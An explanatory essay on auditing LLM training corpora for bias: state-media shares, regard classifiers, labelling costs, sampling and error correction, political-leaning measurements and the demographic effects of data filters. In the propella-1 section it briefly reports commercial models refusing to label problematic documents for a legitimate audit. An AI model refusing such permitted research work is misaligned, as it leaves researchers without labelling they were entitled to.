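Many corpora record the web address of each page, so an auditor can find out who published a document without analysing its text. The largest study of this kind, *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026), introduces WorldStateMedia, a dataset covering state media. State media are news outlets that a government owns, operates or heavily influences, a broad category that includes both the BBC and Russia's RT.

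The team took its list of outlets from State Media Monitor, a database that rates each outlet's independence by looking at its funding, ownership and editorial control. A language model suggested web addresses for the outlets, and the researchers checked each one by hand. This produced 1,183 addresses, which they matched against every page in FineWeb and its multilingual companion, FineWeb-2. After they dropped countries and languages with very few pages, they had 118 million pages from 136 countries in 114 languages. (Many pages appear in several crawls, and removing the repeats would leave 58 million.)

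State media supplied 17.8% of the Uyghur pages in FineWeb-2, the highest share of any language. The shares for Turkmen and Belarusian were 8.3% and 7.8%. In Chinese, which has far more web text of other kinds, state media made up only 0.2%. State media here includes independent public broadcasters, so a high share does not necessarily mean much government propaganda. These broadcasters supplied all of the state media pages in Norwegian Nynorsk and Māori, which also rank near the top at 7.7% and 6.8%. Even in Uyghur, only 58.5% of the state media pages, or about a tenth of all Uyghur pages, came from outlets under government editorial control.

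The English results changed sharply over time. In the 2013 crawls, controlled outlets supplied 39% of state media pages, and by 2025 they supplied 93%. This could give the impression that government-controlled news had flooded the English web. But state media as a whole fell from 0.36% of English pages to 0.19% over the same period. Multiplying the two sets of figures gives a clearer picture:

| Share of all English pages | 2013 | 2025 |
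|---|---|---|
| Controlled state media | 0.14% | 0.18% |
| Independent state media | 0.22% | 0.01% |

Controlled outlets gained a little, while independent ones almost disappeared. Li and colleagues attribute the 2016 shift to a doubling of pages from controlled outlets. The 2024 shift came mainly from publishers, most of them independent, who told web crawlers not to visit their sites. An auditor who saw only the 93% figure might blame governments for a change that resulted in large part from broadcasters protecting their work from AI companies.

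### A result that depends on a borrowed label

The address list shows which pages came from Voice of America, but not whether Voice of America is controlled or independent. For that, Li and colleagues used State Media Monitor's 2025 ratings, which they applied to pages from every year. In 2025, State Media Monitor reclassified the U.S. Agency for Global Media, which runs Voice of America, Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty and Radio Free Asia, from independent to controlled.

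The dataset contains 15.7 million English state media pages from the United States, more than from any other country. All of them would have been labelled independent under the earlier rating, but 58.3% are labelled controlled under the 2025 rating. More than nine million pages, some from as far back as 2013, therefore changed category although their text stayed the same.

The researchers tested how much this mattered by repeating the analysis with the 2022 ratings. The controlled share then rose from 33% to 82%, instead of from 39% to 93%. The upward trend is therefore fairly secure, but the exact percentages depend on the year of the ratings. Neither calculation uses the rating each outlet had when it published the page, which would be the natural choice for a historical trend. The researchers plan to obtain those ratings for later work.

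The two categories also hide large differences. The analysis reduces State Media Monitor's seven levels of control to two, which puts the state outlets of Qatar, Singapore and South Africa in the same category as those of Russia and China. Someone who considers Al Jazeera much freer than RT could accept every page count in the study and still reject the 93% figure.

Address matching also misses state media content that other websites republish. Waight and colleagues (2026) searched for the wording of Chinese state-coordinated media and found that only 12% of matching documents came from known government or news domains. An address doesn't show what a page says, either. Russian outlets in the dataset write that Crimea "rejoined" Russia and Ukrainian outlets write that Russia "annexed" it, but both also publish plenty of material unrelated to the dispute. Sorting pages by the view they express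 therefore requires analysing their text.

### Detecting groups and how writers portray them

*Bias Analysis and Mitigation through Protected Attribute Detection and Regard Classification* (Udagawa, Zhao et al., 2025) describes such a method for social groups. It begins with 97 keywords in ten classes, including nationality, religion and disability. Because these keywords don't always refer to people, a small language model then checks each match. It should accept "Asian visitors" and "blind" as a disability, but reject "Asian cuisine" and "blind date". A second small model labels the regard towards the group, meaning whether the sentence portrays its members positively, negatively or neutrally.

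The team trained both models on example sentences from Common Crawl that Mixtral, a much larger model, had labelled. They then ran the method on sentences from more than 3 million documents. That is a small part of Common Crawl, but the models are light enough to run on far more documents.

The team also measured which words accompany each group. For a word *w* and a group *a*, the basic score is

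*p*(*w*|*a*) ÷ the average of *p*(*w*|*a*) over all groups in the class,

where *p*(*w*|*a*) is the probability that a sentence about the group contains the word. A score of 3 means that the word is three times as common in sentences about that group as it is on average. For Arab people the top words were mostly names, such as "palestinian" and "lebanon", which reveal little about prejudice. The researchers therefore calculated a similar ratio for regard and took the smaller of the two, so that a word scores highly only if it is typical of the group and also tends to come with a particular kind of regard. "Terrorist" then rose to the top of the negative list for Arab people, and "generosity" appeared on the positive list.

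Among racial and ethnic groups, white people had the largest share of sentences with negative regard, at over 20%. Elazar and colleagues had found that sentences mentioning black people had a more negative tone than those about other groups in every corpus they tested. The two findings can both be correct, because regard is meant to measure how a sentence portrays a group rather than its overall tone. An article mourning a black man killed by the police, for example, has a negative tone without portraying him badly. But the classifier may not separate the two reliably. The words most closely tied to negative regard for black people include "shot", "cops" and "breathe", which suggests that it sometimes misclassified sympathy for a victim as hostility.

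Given the white default, the sentences that do mention whiteness may disproportionately concern racism, which could explain the high figure for white people. Udagawa and colleagues propose that a fair corpus should have balanced regard across groups, and they tried removing negative sentences until these made up at most 1% for every group. This cut the frequency of "supremacist" in sentences about white people to 19% of its original level. The sentences eligible for removal include one reporting that three white men shouted racist comments as they attacked someone. Removing such reports makes the corpus fairer by their standard but less accurate.

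### Labelling 24 trillion tokens

Developers run classifiers over entire corpora mostly to find useful training text, as with FineWeb-Edu. Essential AI did this for *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), a collection of 23.6 billion web documents containing 24 trillion tokens. A classifier with 0.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) labelled each document in 12 categories. These include subject, page type, reading level and technical correctness, but none concerns bias or values.

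*propella-1* (Idahl, Droste and colleagues, 2026) provides labels for more than 3 billion documents on 18 properties, including commercial bias, harmful content and the countries to which a document is relevant. The labelling instructions run to about 8,000 words. In one run, 3,936 GPUs labelled about 500 million documents in three and a half hours. None of the properties covers political stance or the portrayal of social groups, but the same technique could handle them if someone wrote the instructions and prepared suitable examples.

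Both projects trained their classifiers on labels from larger models and tested them mainly by comparing their labels with those of other models. A high score therefore shows agreement between models, which may share the same mistakes. The commercial models that Idahl and colleagues used also sometimes refused to label problematic documents, so the team had to label a small number by hand. Someone auditing hateful or extremist text for bias would probably meet such refusals more often.

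### The cost of a full pass

The computing cost of running a classifier over a corpus is easy to estimate. For each token, a model performs about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. The total is therefore

operations = 2 × parameters × tokens.

For a classifier with 0.5 billion parameters and a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, this comes to 1.5 × 10²² operations. A modern GPU that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would need about 10,400 hours. The dollar figures below assume a rental price of $3 per GPU-hour.

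| Classifier | Operations | GPU-hours | Time on 500 GPUs | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 1.5 × 10²² | 10,400 | 21 hours | $31,000 |
| 30 billion parameters | 9 × 10²³ | 625,000 | 52 days | $1.9 million |

Actual computing time can be several times higher. By the same formula, labelling the 24 trillion tokens of *Essential-Web v1.0* should have taken about 16,700 GPU-hours, but it took about 90,000, on 512 GPUs running for a week. One reason is that the classifier wrote out its labels as text, which is slow, using an average of 51 tokens per document. The team estimates that a version that produced the labels directly would run 2.7 times faster. The small classifier was still much faster than the 32-billion-parameter model that supplied its training labels. At the speed the team measured for that model, the same job would have taken about 4.7 million GPU-hours.

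These sums are modest for a large developer. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token and labelling takes two, so running a 30-billion-parameter classifier over a corpus takes a third as much compute as training a model of that size on it. Running the 0.5-billion-parameter classifier takes less than 1% of that training compute. A university group could probably afford the small classifier but not the large one.

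Computing power therefore largely solves the problem of size. An auditor can find material too rare to turn up in a sample, such as pages in a small language or about a small religious group. The auditor can also label the corpus several times under competing definitions, so that people who disagree about, for instance, what counts as hostile to immigrants can each see the result of their own definition.

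More computing power neither settles which definition to use nor corrects a classifier's systematic errors. If nearly all of the 9.7 billion web documents in the Dolma 3 pool are neutral on some question and a classifier wrongly flags 2% of the neutral ones, a full pass produces about 190 million false flags, and running it again reproduces them. A larger classifier may make fewer mistakes, but people still have to check by reading some of the documents and comparing their own judgements with the labels.

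## Sampling a corpus and correcting for the classifier's errors

An auditor who cannot label a whole corpus can label a random sample of it. If every document has the same chance of selection, the share of the sample with some property will usually be close to the share in the corpus, and the auditor can calculate how close it is likely to be. That calculation covers only the error from random sampling. The classifier's mislabeling adds a separate error, which a larger sample does not reduce.

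### Why the size of the corpus hardly matters

Suppose that a share *p* of the documents in a corpus have some property, and an auditor draws *n* documents at random. In about 95% of such samples, the share in the sample will differ from *p* by no more than the margin of error:

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*).

The formula does not include the size of the corpus, because a randomly drawn document has the same probability *p* of having the property whether it comes from ten million documents or ten billion. (The margin shrinks slightly when the sample makes up a noticeable part of the corpus. For 500,000 documents out of ten million, it shrinks by about 2.5%.)

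A sample of 500,000 documents would give these results:

| Share of the corpus | Expected number in the sample | Margin of error | Margin as a percentage of the share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50,000 | 0.08 points | 0.8% |
| 1% | 5,000 | 0.03 points | 3% |
| 0.01% | 50 | 0.003 points | 28% |
| 0.0001% | 0.5 | No useful estimate | No useful estimate |

Such a sample would measure the share of political documents very accurately but reveal little about a religion mentioned in one document in a million. In a corpus of ten billion documents, 10,000 would mention it, but the sample would miss all of them about 61% of the time.

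### What an auditor can conclude from finding nothing

If a share *p* of documents have a property, the chance that *n* random documents all lack it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% and solving for *p* gives almost exactly 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If none of the *n* documents has the property, one can be 95% confident that the true share is below 3/*n*. Medical researchers face the same problem when no patient in a trial suffers a side effect, and *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives the exact formula for small trials. *Missing data as data* applies the rule to very large datasets.

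If an auditor finds no hits in a sample of 500,000 documents, the upper limit on the rate is six in a million. The Dolma 3 pool of Ettinger and colleagues holds 9.97 billion documents, so the auditor could rule out only totals above about 60,000.

The odds are worse for a small set of documents, such as 250 pages that a propagandist planted. A sample of 500,000 documents from ten billion has only about a 1% chance of including any of them. For a 95% chance of including at least one, the auditor would need to sample about 120 million documents. A search index works much better if the auditor knows some of the wording.

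Auditors can also find more of the rare documents by sampling some documents at a higher rate than others. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam et al., 2026) describes how Pinterest does this to estimate what share of views go to content that breaks its rules. An existing model gives each item a risk score, and Pinterest samples items with high scores and many views more often. It then divides each item's contribution to the estimate by its probability of selection. Every item still needs some chance of selection, so Pinterest adds a small constant to each score. Poor scores make the estimate less precise but do not make it systematically too high or too low. In the same way, a corpus auditor could sample documents that mention a small religion at 100 times the normal rate and count each as one hundredth of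 a document.

Pinterest weights items by views to measure what its users see. An auditor has a similar choice between counting documents and counting tokens. In Olmo 3's training mixture, academic PDFs make up about 2% of the documents but 13.6% of the tokens, because they are much longer than web pages. A random sample of documents would therefore greatly understate their share of the training text.

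### Political leaning in six datasets

In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) used random samples to estimate how much training text leans left or right, and compared the stances in the text with those of the trained models. They chose Olmo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, three families of open models whose pretraining data barely overlap. For Olmo 3, they also sampled Dolmino 3 (the data used between pretraining and post-training) and two post-training datasets, one of example answers and one of paired better and worse answers.

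They drew the samples by reservoir sampling, which gives every document an equal chance of selection without loading the corpus into memory or counting it first. To sample 500,000 documents, the software keeps the first 500,000 it reads. It then adds each later document, number *i*, with probability 500,000/*i*, and discards a random document from the sample to make room. Later documents are less likely to enter the sample, but earlier ones have more chances to be discarded, and the two effects cancel exactly. The team excluded the code and mathematics subsets and then removed non-English documents, so the percentages describe only the remaining text.

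Two language models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B, labelled each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. "Neutral" covered both centrist and non-political documents. If one label was neutral and the other was left or right, the team used the left or right label. If one was left and the other right, the team used Gemma's label. The models' instructions defined left and right in American terms, listing "death tax" as a right-leaning phrase and "estate tax" as a left-leaning one, although "estate tax" is also the tax's legal name.

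| Dataset | Documents | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-to-right ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 (Olmo 3 pretraining) | 473,837 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 (1.73–1.82) |
| Dolmino 3 (Olmo 3, between stages) | 188,107 | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 (1.59–1.73) |
| RefinedWeb (Falcon 2 pretraining) | 194,335 | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 (2.17–2.38) |
| The Pile (Pythia pretraining) | 174,849 | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 (2.45–2.66) |
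| Example answers (Olmo 3 post-training) | 144,927 | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 (5.75–6.90) |
| Answer pairs (Olmo 3 post-training) | 223,736 | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 (4.17–4.80) |

Left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones in every dataset. Post-training data contains less political material than pretraining data, but that material is more lopsided. Left-leaning documents more often discuss minority rights, renewable energy and affordable housing, while right-leaning ones more often discuss markets, taxation, Christianity and guns.

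Labelling 100,000 documents took about 24 hours on one GPU. At that rate, all six samples would have needed about 340 GPU-hours, or roughly $1,000 at $3 an hour. Labelling all 3.87 billion documents in Olmo 3's training mixture would take about 930,000 GPU-hours and cost $2.8 million.

Ceron and colleagues also checked the direction of the imbalance by publisher. They matched web addresses to 94 popular American news outlets and counted 74 of them as left-leaning, because more of their articles in a hand-labelled collection leaned left than right. Left-leaning outlets supplied 84.6% of the matched documents in Dolma 3, 85.9% in RefinedWeb and 79.9% in Dolmino 3. However, 74 out of 94 is 79%, so a corpus that drew equally on every outlet would show most of the same imbalance. The result therefore depends heavily on which outlets were listed.

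### Comparing the data with the models

To compare the data with the models, the team needed the same measurement for both. They chose eight policy issues and had another language model, GPT-5.4 mini, record whether each political document supported or opposed each policy. The stance of a dataset on an issue is

(supporting documents − opposing documents) ÷ (supporting documents + opposing documents),

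which runs from −1 to 1. In the Pile, 1,061 documents supported more environmental protection and 313 opposed it, for a stance of 0.54.

To test the models, the team used 239 policy statements from websites that help voters in seven European countries choose a party. They gave each model 72 versions of every statement, with different wordings and instructions, and collected 30 answers to each version. A model that consistently agreed with statements favouring a policy would score close to 1 on that issue, and one whose answers were inconsistent would score close to 0.

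They then calculated the correlation between each model's eight stances and those of a dataset used to train it. A correlation of 1 means the two sets of numbers rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they have no linear relationship. The mean across seven model-dataset pairs was 0.88. The highest, 0.96, was for Olmo 3 after it learned from the example answers. Olmo 3 already had a correlation of 0.92 with its pretraining data before any post-training.

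Ceron and colleagues do not recommend balancing the data, arguing that giving every opinion equal room could mean including defences of Nazism. They call what they measured "stances" rather than "bias" because readers tend to see bias as something to correct. They ask developers to document the political make-up of their data so that others can monitor its effects and decide which models to use.

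### Eight issues and similar corpora

Each correlation rests on only eight points, one per policy issue, so the uncertainty is large. The correlation of 0.88 for Falcon 2 and RefinedWeb is weaker evidence than it looks, because its 95% interval runs from 0.46 to 0.98. For Pythia and the Pile, the correlation is 0.66 and the interval includes zero, which the team attributes to Pythia's many invalid answers. The other five pairings all involve versions of Olmo 3, so the seven correlations are far from independent.

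A harder problem is that the corpora resemble each other. These are the stances of two that share almost no sources, calculated from the team's counts of documents:

| Policy | Left-leaning position | RefinedWeb | The Pile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expanded environmental protection | Support | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Liberal society | Support | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Expanded social welfare | Support | 0.36 | 0.37 |
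| Open foreign policy | Support | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Restrictive migration policy | Oppose | −0.09 | −0.07 |
| Law and order | Oppose | −0.13 | −0.16 |
| Restrictive financial policy | Oppose | −0.41 | −0.47 |
| Liberal economic policy | Oppose | −0.49 | −0.47 |

Across these issues the two corpora correlate at 0.997, and the average for all pairs of pretraining datasets is 0.96. A model might therefore correlate just as well with a corpus that its developers never used. For Falcon 2 and the Pile, this follows from the published figures. If a model has a correlation of *a* with one corpus, and that corpus has a correlation of *b* with another, the model's correlation with the other corpus must be at least

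*ab* − √((1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²)).

With *a* = 0.88 and *b* = 0.997, the minimum is 0.84. Falcon 2 therefore matches the Pile about as well as it matches its own training data, and better than Pythia matches the Pile.

A hypothetical model that took the left-leaning position on every issue, scoring 1 on the first four policies in the table and −1 on the others, would have a correlation of 0.91 with RefinedWeb, higher than Falcon 2's. The test can therefore show that the models and the data both lean left on most of the issues, but it can barely distinguish one source of that leaning from another.

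Ceron and colleagues say that their correlations do not establish causation, which would require evidence such as retraining a model on altered data. They chose corpora with little overlap so that shared documents could not explain the results. This was sensible, but a sharper test needs corpora with different stances. If some models were trained on corpora that supported free markets and others on corpora that opposed them, an auditor could check whether each model matched its own corpus more closely than the other corpora.

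### When most of the flagged documents are wrong

The ratios also depend on how often the classifier is wrong. Recall is the share of true cases that a classifier flags, and specificity is the share of other documents that it correctly leaves alone. Suppose 1% of documents favour some policy, and an auditor looks for them with a classifier that has 80% recall and 98% specificity. For 100,000 documents, the results would be:

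| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True cases | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Other documents | 1,980 | 97,020 | 99,000 |
| Total | 2,780 | 97,220 | 100,000 |

Precision, the share of flagged documents that are true cases, is 800 out of 2,780, or 29%. The auditor would report that 2.78% of the corpus favours the policy, nearly three times the true figure. Dobi and colleagues give a more extreme case, in which only 0.1% of items have a property. Even if the classifier wrongly flags just 0.1% of the other items, about half of its flags will be wrong.

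With the same recall and specificity but a prevalence of 30%, precision would rise to 94%, but the auditor would report a prevalence of only 25.4%. *Continuous Sweep for Binary Quantification Learning* (2023) shows that simply counting a classifier's labels is correct on average at only one prevalence. For this classifier, that prevalence is 9.1%. The count would be too high on average for anything rarer and too low for anything more common, so corpora would look more alike than they are.

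If the auditor knows the error rates, there is a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies it to labels from language models:

true share = (measured share − false positive rate) ÷ (recall − false positive rate).

The false positive rate is 100% minus the specificity, or 2% in the example. The corrected share is (2.78 − 2) ÷ (80 − 2) = 1%.

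The auditor has to estimate the error rates from documents that people have labelled, and small errors in those estimates can greatly change the corrected share. Suppose people check 500 documents that should not be flagged and find that the classifier flagged 2% of them. The margin of error is about 1.2 points, so the real rate could be anything from 0.8% to 3.2%. The corrected share could then be anything from zero to 2.5%, even if the auditor knows the recall perfectly. Narrowing the margin to 0.2 points would require nearly 19,000 hand-labelled documents.

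*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the correction is even less stable when the classifier is poor, because recall is then close to the false positive rate and the formula divides by a number near zero. The correction fails completely if the classifier flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of language models that check the work of automated transaction agents, describes a batch in which the checking model flagged no faults. No formula could recover the true rate from that result, and only human checks could show how many faults the model had missed.

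### Recalculating the political ratio

Ceron and colleagues report precision and recall for their political classifier on two sets of documents that people had labelled. One set has 2,923 articles from American news outlets, and the other has 145 left-leaning and right-leaning documents from the Dolma training data.

| Test set | Left precision | Left recall | Right precision | Right recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
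| News articles | 83% | 59% | 80% | 75% |
| Training documents | 97% | 81% | 85% | 89% |

In both tests the classifier missed more left-leaning documents than right-leaning ones, usually by labeling them neutral. The team acknowledges that its figures may therefore understate the left-leaning share.

A rough correction is to multiply each count by precision, which removes the false cases, and divide it by recall, which adds the missed ones. The Dolma 3 sample had 18,196 documents labelled left-leaning and 10,260 labelled right-leaning, a ratio of 1.77. With the rates from the news articles, the counts become about 25,600 and 10,900, and the ratio rises to 2.3. With the rates from the training documents, it rises to 2.2. Both corrected ratios are well outside the published interval of 1.73 to 1.82. The team calculated that interval by repeatedly resampling the same labelled documents, so it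 reflects sampling error but not errors in the labels.

This is an illustration rather than a better estimate, because precision changes with the mix of documents. The news test set was 39% left-leaning, 39% neutral and 21% right-leaning, whereas the classifier labelled 94% of the Dolma 3 sample neutral. The types of document also differ, and recipes or product pages may confuse a classifier less than news reports do. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) treats changes in the share of each class and changes in the content of the documents as separate problems. A correction designed for one may not work for the other.

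Applying the Rogan–Gladen correction with the rates from the news articles gives an impossible answer. The classifier gave 14% of the neutral articles a political label. At that rate, at least 13% of the Dolma 3 sample would have a political label, but only 6% does. The false positive rate on ordinary web pages must be much lower, but neither test set measures it. The 145 training documents include no neutral ones, so that test could not detect neutral pages mislabeled as political, and its 97% precision for left-leaning documents is probably too high.

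The missing rate could change the ratio in either direction. Suppose the classifier wrongly labelled 2% of the neutral documents in Dolma 3 as left-leaning and 0.5% as right-leaning. Removing those errors would bring the ratio below 1.2 before any adjustment for recall. If it had instead labelled 0.5% as left-leaning and 1.5% as right-leaning, the ratio would be above 4. Nothing suggests that the errors are that uneven, and the publisher check gives some support for the direction of the imbalance. That direction is therefore more certain than the ratio of 1.77, whose second decimal place means very little.

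### Checking the labels by hand

*Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science studies with 18 language models and tested 2,361 hypotheses on the resulting 13 million labels. A typical hypothesis was that Conservative manifestos express more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. Even with the best models tested, the labels led to the wrong statistical conclusion for about 31% of the hypotheses. Missing a real difference was more common than finding a false one. The risk of a wrong conclusion ranged from 5% for detecting humour to over 65% for classifying ideology and framing with some models and instructions. Classifying ideology and framing is close to what a political audit measures.

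Part of the problem is that researchers can choose from many models and instructions. By picking among them, Baumann and colleagues could produce a false finding for 94.4% of the hypotheses where no real difference existed. Ceron and colleagues saw similar variation when they tested instructions for the political labels. On a scale that combines precision and recall, GPT-5.4 mini scored 0.74 with one set of instructions and 0.49 with another, while the older Llama 3.3 scored 0.72 with the second set. Ceron and colleagues picked their final models and instructions using the same news articles on which they report accuracy, so the reported accuracy may be slightly too high.

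Random labelling errors mostly weaken associations, whereas systematic errors shift averages, according to *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026). A left-to-right ratio is therefore most at risk from errors that fall more heavily on one side. An auditor can measure these by having people label a random part of the very sample that the classifier labelled. In the simplest form of one method, which *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* describes, the estimate is

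classifier's share in the full sample + (human share − classifier's share in the hand-labelled part).

If people label 3% of a subsample as left-leaning and the classifier labels 4% of it that way, the auditor subtracts one percentage point from the classifier's result for the full sample. This correction doesn't require error rates measured on other text, such as news articles. It still treats the human labels as correct, although the two people who labelled documents for Ceron and colleagues agreed only moderately on some issues.

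For Dolma 3, most of the documents people would have to read are ones the classifier called neutral. The sample contains about 445,000 of these, and if 1% actually lean left, the true number of left-leaning documents is about a quarter higher than the classifier's count. Measuring a rate of 1% to within 0.2 percentage points would require hand-labelling about 9,500 documents. The team's outside annotator, paid €15 an hour, took 22 hours to judge eight issues in each of 200 documents. At that pace, 9,500 documents would take more than 1,000 hours and cost about €16,000. Judging only whether each document leans left or right would be quicker, but the human reading would probably still cost several times as much as the computing.

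## Values introduced by filtering

Searching, labelling and sampling reveal only what is in the finished corpus. By that stage, developers have usually discarded most of the text they collected, as Ettinger and colleagues did for Dolma 3. A filtering rule that looks purely technical can remove far more of one group's writing than another's.

### Four kinds of filter

A word blocklist removes every document that contains a listed word. The best-known list was first made to keep obscene words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions. Google researchers later used it to build C4, and *MiniLingua* (2025), which describes a small European model, still uses a multilingual version.

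An address blocklist removes whole websites. *FineWeb2* (2025) drops listed adult sites before extracting text from their pages, so the developers never have a readable copy of what they discard.

A quality classifier scores each document by how closely it resembles text that the developers consider good. OpenAI trained one for GPT-3 to distinguish Wikipedia, books and web pages popular on Reddit from random pages in Common Crawl. According to *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025), most leading models now rely on such classifiers. They improve test scores largely because they remove bad text, not because the text they keep is closer to the good examples.

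A toxicity classifier estimates whether a document is abusive or hateful. *Apertus* (2025) applied such classifiers to web text in nine languages, but not to FineWeb-Edu, on the assumption that its educational filter was already selective enough.

An auditor cannot reconstruct the effect of any of these filters from the finished corpus. Suppose a group's writing makes up a share *s* of the documents before filtering, and a filter removes a share *g* of the group's documents and a share *r* of all documents. Afterwards, the group's share is

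*s* × (1 − *g*) ÷ (1 − *r*).

A group's writing may be scarce in the finished corpus because the group wrote little, the crawler missed its websites, or the filter removed most of its writing. To tell these causes apart, the auditor needs the documents from before filtering.

### The C4 blocklist

Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) could make this comparison in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* because they had versions of C4 with and without the blocklist. The list removed 30 million of 395 million documents, or 7.6%, but these held 21% of the tokens because longer documents are more likely to contain a listed word.

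The team sorted 100,000 of the removed documents into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others dealt with medicine, science, law or politics. The team also found that, among mentions of gender, sexual orientation, race and religion, the blocklist was most likely to remove words for sexual orientation, such as "gay" and "lesbian". Most of the documents with these two words in a small sample that the team read by hand were the kind the list was meant to catch, but 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were not offensive or sexual. These included discussions of same-sex marriage and relationships.

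Removal rates also varied widely by dialect. The blocklist removed 42% of the documents that a classifier identified as African American English and 32% of those it identified as Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those it identified as White-aligned English. By the formula above, a removal rate of 42% would cut the share of African American English by about 37%. This is consistent with *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025), which later found that African American English made up 0.11% of documents without the blocklist and 0.07% with it.

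Both teams used a dialect classifier trained on tweets, and it makes many mistakes on web pages. Deas and colleagues asked three native speakers to check some of the documents, and they found features of the dialect in only 23% of those the classifier had labelled with over 90% confidence. Many of the others were lists of search terms and musicians' names, so part of the 42% may be spam. But in a separate count of grammatical features, such as "he at home" for "he is at home", the blocklist also made every feature rarer. This makes the direction of the effect fairly certain, but its size is still unclear.

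### What quality filters favour

Developers of a quality classifier have to choose examples of good writing rather than list forbidden words. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) argue in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* that such filtering "necessarily implies a value judgment". They rebuilt GPT-3's filter from OpenAI's description and ran it on 910,000 articles from newspapers at 1,410 American high schools. School newspapers were suitable because the team could match each school's location with census data.

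Articles from larger schools in wealthier, more educated and more urban areas received higher scores. Each effect was modest after adjusting for the others. A school's average score was one percentage point higher with a doubling of local home values, a quadrupling of the number of students, or a 17-point increase in the share of adults with degrees. Together, all the factors explained only 14% of the variation between schools. Schools in Democratic-leaning counties also scored higher before adjusting for wealth or education.

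Subject and style mattered more. Among 10,000 opinion pieces, those entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food, and using "I" or "you" lowered the score by about five points. The filter had no information about home values, so a likely explanation is that students at well-funded schools write more like the professional journalists whose work served as the example of high quality.

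The scores were also largely unrelated to other standards of quality. Gururangan and colleagues found no significant difference in scores between articles from reliable and unreliable news outlets. The filter rated Pulitzer-winning poetry and plays below fan fiction.

In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) extended the test to 10.3 million websites whose owners describe themselves on an "about" page. They found that quality classifiers partly filter by subject. When they kept only the 10% of pages most similar to pages linked from Reddit, 43% of game developers' pages remained. When they instead removed the bottom 10%, they lost 31% of home inspectors' pages.

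Contrary to expectations, individuals' pages were kept more often than those of organisations, and a country's economic output was not significantly related to its scores. But one language detector was 2.4 times as likely to remove pages linked to East Asia as pages linked to Northern Europe, although all the pages had already passed a looser test for English. Many of the low-scoring pages mixed English with another language or contained unfamiliar names.

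More recent filters have similar effects on dialect. Deas and colleagues tested 16 and found that 13 were more likely to remove African American Language than the English associated with white Americans. Documents in the dialect make up about 0.03% of FineWeb but 0.0009% of FineWeb-Edu, a thirtyfold drop. These figures come from the same unreliable classifier, but its errors would have to differ greatly between the two corpora to explain the gap. Some kinds of slant change less. Ceron and colleagues found that left-leaning documents still outnumbered right-leaning ones after further curation of Olmo 3's data.

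### Whom harm filters remove

In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026) compared how seven filters affect mentions of people of different genders and origins. They took five samples of about 103,000 English pages each from the August 2024 release of Common Crawl. They used software to find people's names on these pages and match them to a list of 10.8 million people from Wikidata, a public database related to Wikipedia. The list gave each person's gender and origin. One category of origin, "post-colonial", includes minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans.

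The table shows the average number of mentions in a sample and the share that each filter removed:

| | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions before filtering | 85,276 | 15,272 | 22,185 | 5,292 |
| C4's word blocklist | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| Hatebase word list | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Perspective toxicity classifier | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
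| FastText toxicity classifier | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Profanity-check classifier | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% |
| Quality: resemblance to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
| Quality: resemblance to pages linked from Reddit | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

All five harm filters removed mentions of women at a higher rate than mentions of men, although the difference was tiny for Perspective. Pornography explains part of the gap. Among the Western women whose mentions the harm filters removed, the most common occupation was pornographic actor, which was not in the top five before filtering. Stranisci and Hardmeier accept that removing such material is not necessarily bad, but object that it makes women even rarer in the data.

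C4's blocklist has little effect on the overall balance, lowering women's share of mentions from 21.5% to 21.2%. The Reddit-based quality filter raises their share to 24.7%, because it removes mentions of men at a higher rate. Using both filters would probably produce a larger share of mentions of women than the unfiltered web contains. The shortage of women in the original pages is much greater than anything these harm filters add.

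Filters also differ in what they flag as harmful, so the choice of filter affects which harms are removed. The most common matches for C4's blocklist were sexual words, while those for the Hatebase list included "slave" and "married to". Profanity-check flagged only 36% of the sentences that the FastText classifier flagged.

Quality filters are a poor substitute for harm filters. The Reddit-based quality filter kept 55% of all sentences but 69% of those the harm filters had flagged, so flagged sentences made up a larger share of the remaining text. The Apertus developers may still be right to trust FineWeb-Edu, since its classifier selects for educational value, but this should be tested separately.

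The method covers only people prominent enough to have a Wikidata entry. It would not count sentences about "migrants" or "Muslims" in general, or most people's blogs about their own lives.

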